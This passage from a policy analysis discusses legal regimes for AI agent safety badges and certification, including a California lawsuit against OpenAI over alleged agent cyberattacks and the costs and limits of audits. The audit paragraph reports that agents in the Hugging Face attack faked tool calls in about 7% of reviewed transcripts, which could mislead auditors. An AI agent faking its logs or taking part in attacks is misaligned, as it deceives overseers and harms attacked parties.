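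On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the state alleges both inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements about safety. The case may show how precise a safety statement must be before a company is liable for it. Breaking a promise made under the White House accord could also lead to a deception claim, as TRUSTe's broken promise of yearly reviews did.

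EU consumer law bans false or misleading information about a product's risks or the results of its tests, if the information is likely to affect a consumer's decision. Authorities can require the seller to prove its factual claims. Claiming to have a certificate that nobody awarded is always illegal. These rules protect consumers, so a company that bought Pellow's agent would have to rely mainly on its contract and on separate rules against misleading advertising to businesses.

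Under the AI Act, a developer that breaks its duties, for example by falsely declaring that a high-risk system conforms, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A false entry in a voluntary registry carries no such fine.

### A ban on home-made green badges

The EU bans self-awarded sustainability labels, which raise much the same problem as the free safety badge. Since 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 has prohibited companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless it is based on a certification scheme or was established by a public authority. The ban applies even if the product is less harmful than its rivals.

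A qualifying scheme must publish its requirements, admit any company that can meet them, and provide for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the company using the label must monitor compliance.

The directive covers labels about environmental or social characteristics, so it probably doesn't cover a badge for an agent's security. If a similar rule applied to safety badges, ibuildbots and AgentRisk would probably have to stop offering theirs to developers who sell to consumers. AIUC-1 might need changes too, because AIUC owns the scheme and runs the quarterly tests itself. Singapore's device labels would qualify at every level, including those without a device test, because a public agency created them. Such a rule would therefore remove badges that companies award themselves, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone had tested the product.

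### Should the law require a safety record?

The main argument for a legal requirement is that it would cover developers who avoid a voluntary registry's test. The registry can do little to them except leave them out. A law can also impose fines large enough to make false entries unprofitable. That matters most when the people at risk, such as job applicants or suppliers, did not choose the agent.

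In *Certified Uncertain*, written for the advocacy group Committee for Justice, Depp argues against mandatory certification. He contends that no finite test can show how a changing system will behave with every user and tool, and that fixed costs favour large companies. Suppose a full test costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, and an agent needs one every month. The yearly cost of $60,000 would be 12% of revenue for a developer with $500,000 in sales, and 0.06% for one with $100 million. Illinois largely avoids this problem by requiring audits only of very large companies, but a public record for agents would have to cover small developers too.

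Audits of complex systems can cost far more. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of model access, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the access free, and the investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Depp notes that the investigators still reached only preliminary conclusions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained tool calls the agents had successfully faked. An auditor who relies on an agent's own logs could miss these.

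Agents also change faster than standards can be written. The EU has already postponed its Annex III requirements by 16 months. In California, Citizen Portal reports, a Chamber of Commerce representative called AB 1405 premature because auditors lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust. Her members have an interest in fewer rules, but there is still no agreed pass mark for agents. If legislators set one now, they might have to either fail nearly every agent or approve some that attackers can easily deceive.

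Depp also worries that companies will use certificates to avoid liability. In the United States, federal approval of some medical devices prevents injured patients from bringing certain claims under state law. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. This rule is better because a good audit still helps a developer in court, but the developer remains responsible for risks the auditor missed.

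These objections are much stronger against a compulsory test than against a compulsory declaration. Declaring an agent's tools and permissions requires no pass mark and costs a small developer little, and the law can already punish a false declaration. Legislators could first require tests for agents whose mistakes would harm people who never agreed to use them. For other agents, a ban on self-awarded safety badges would cost developers nothing unless they display one.
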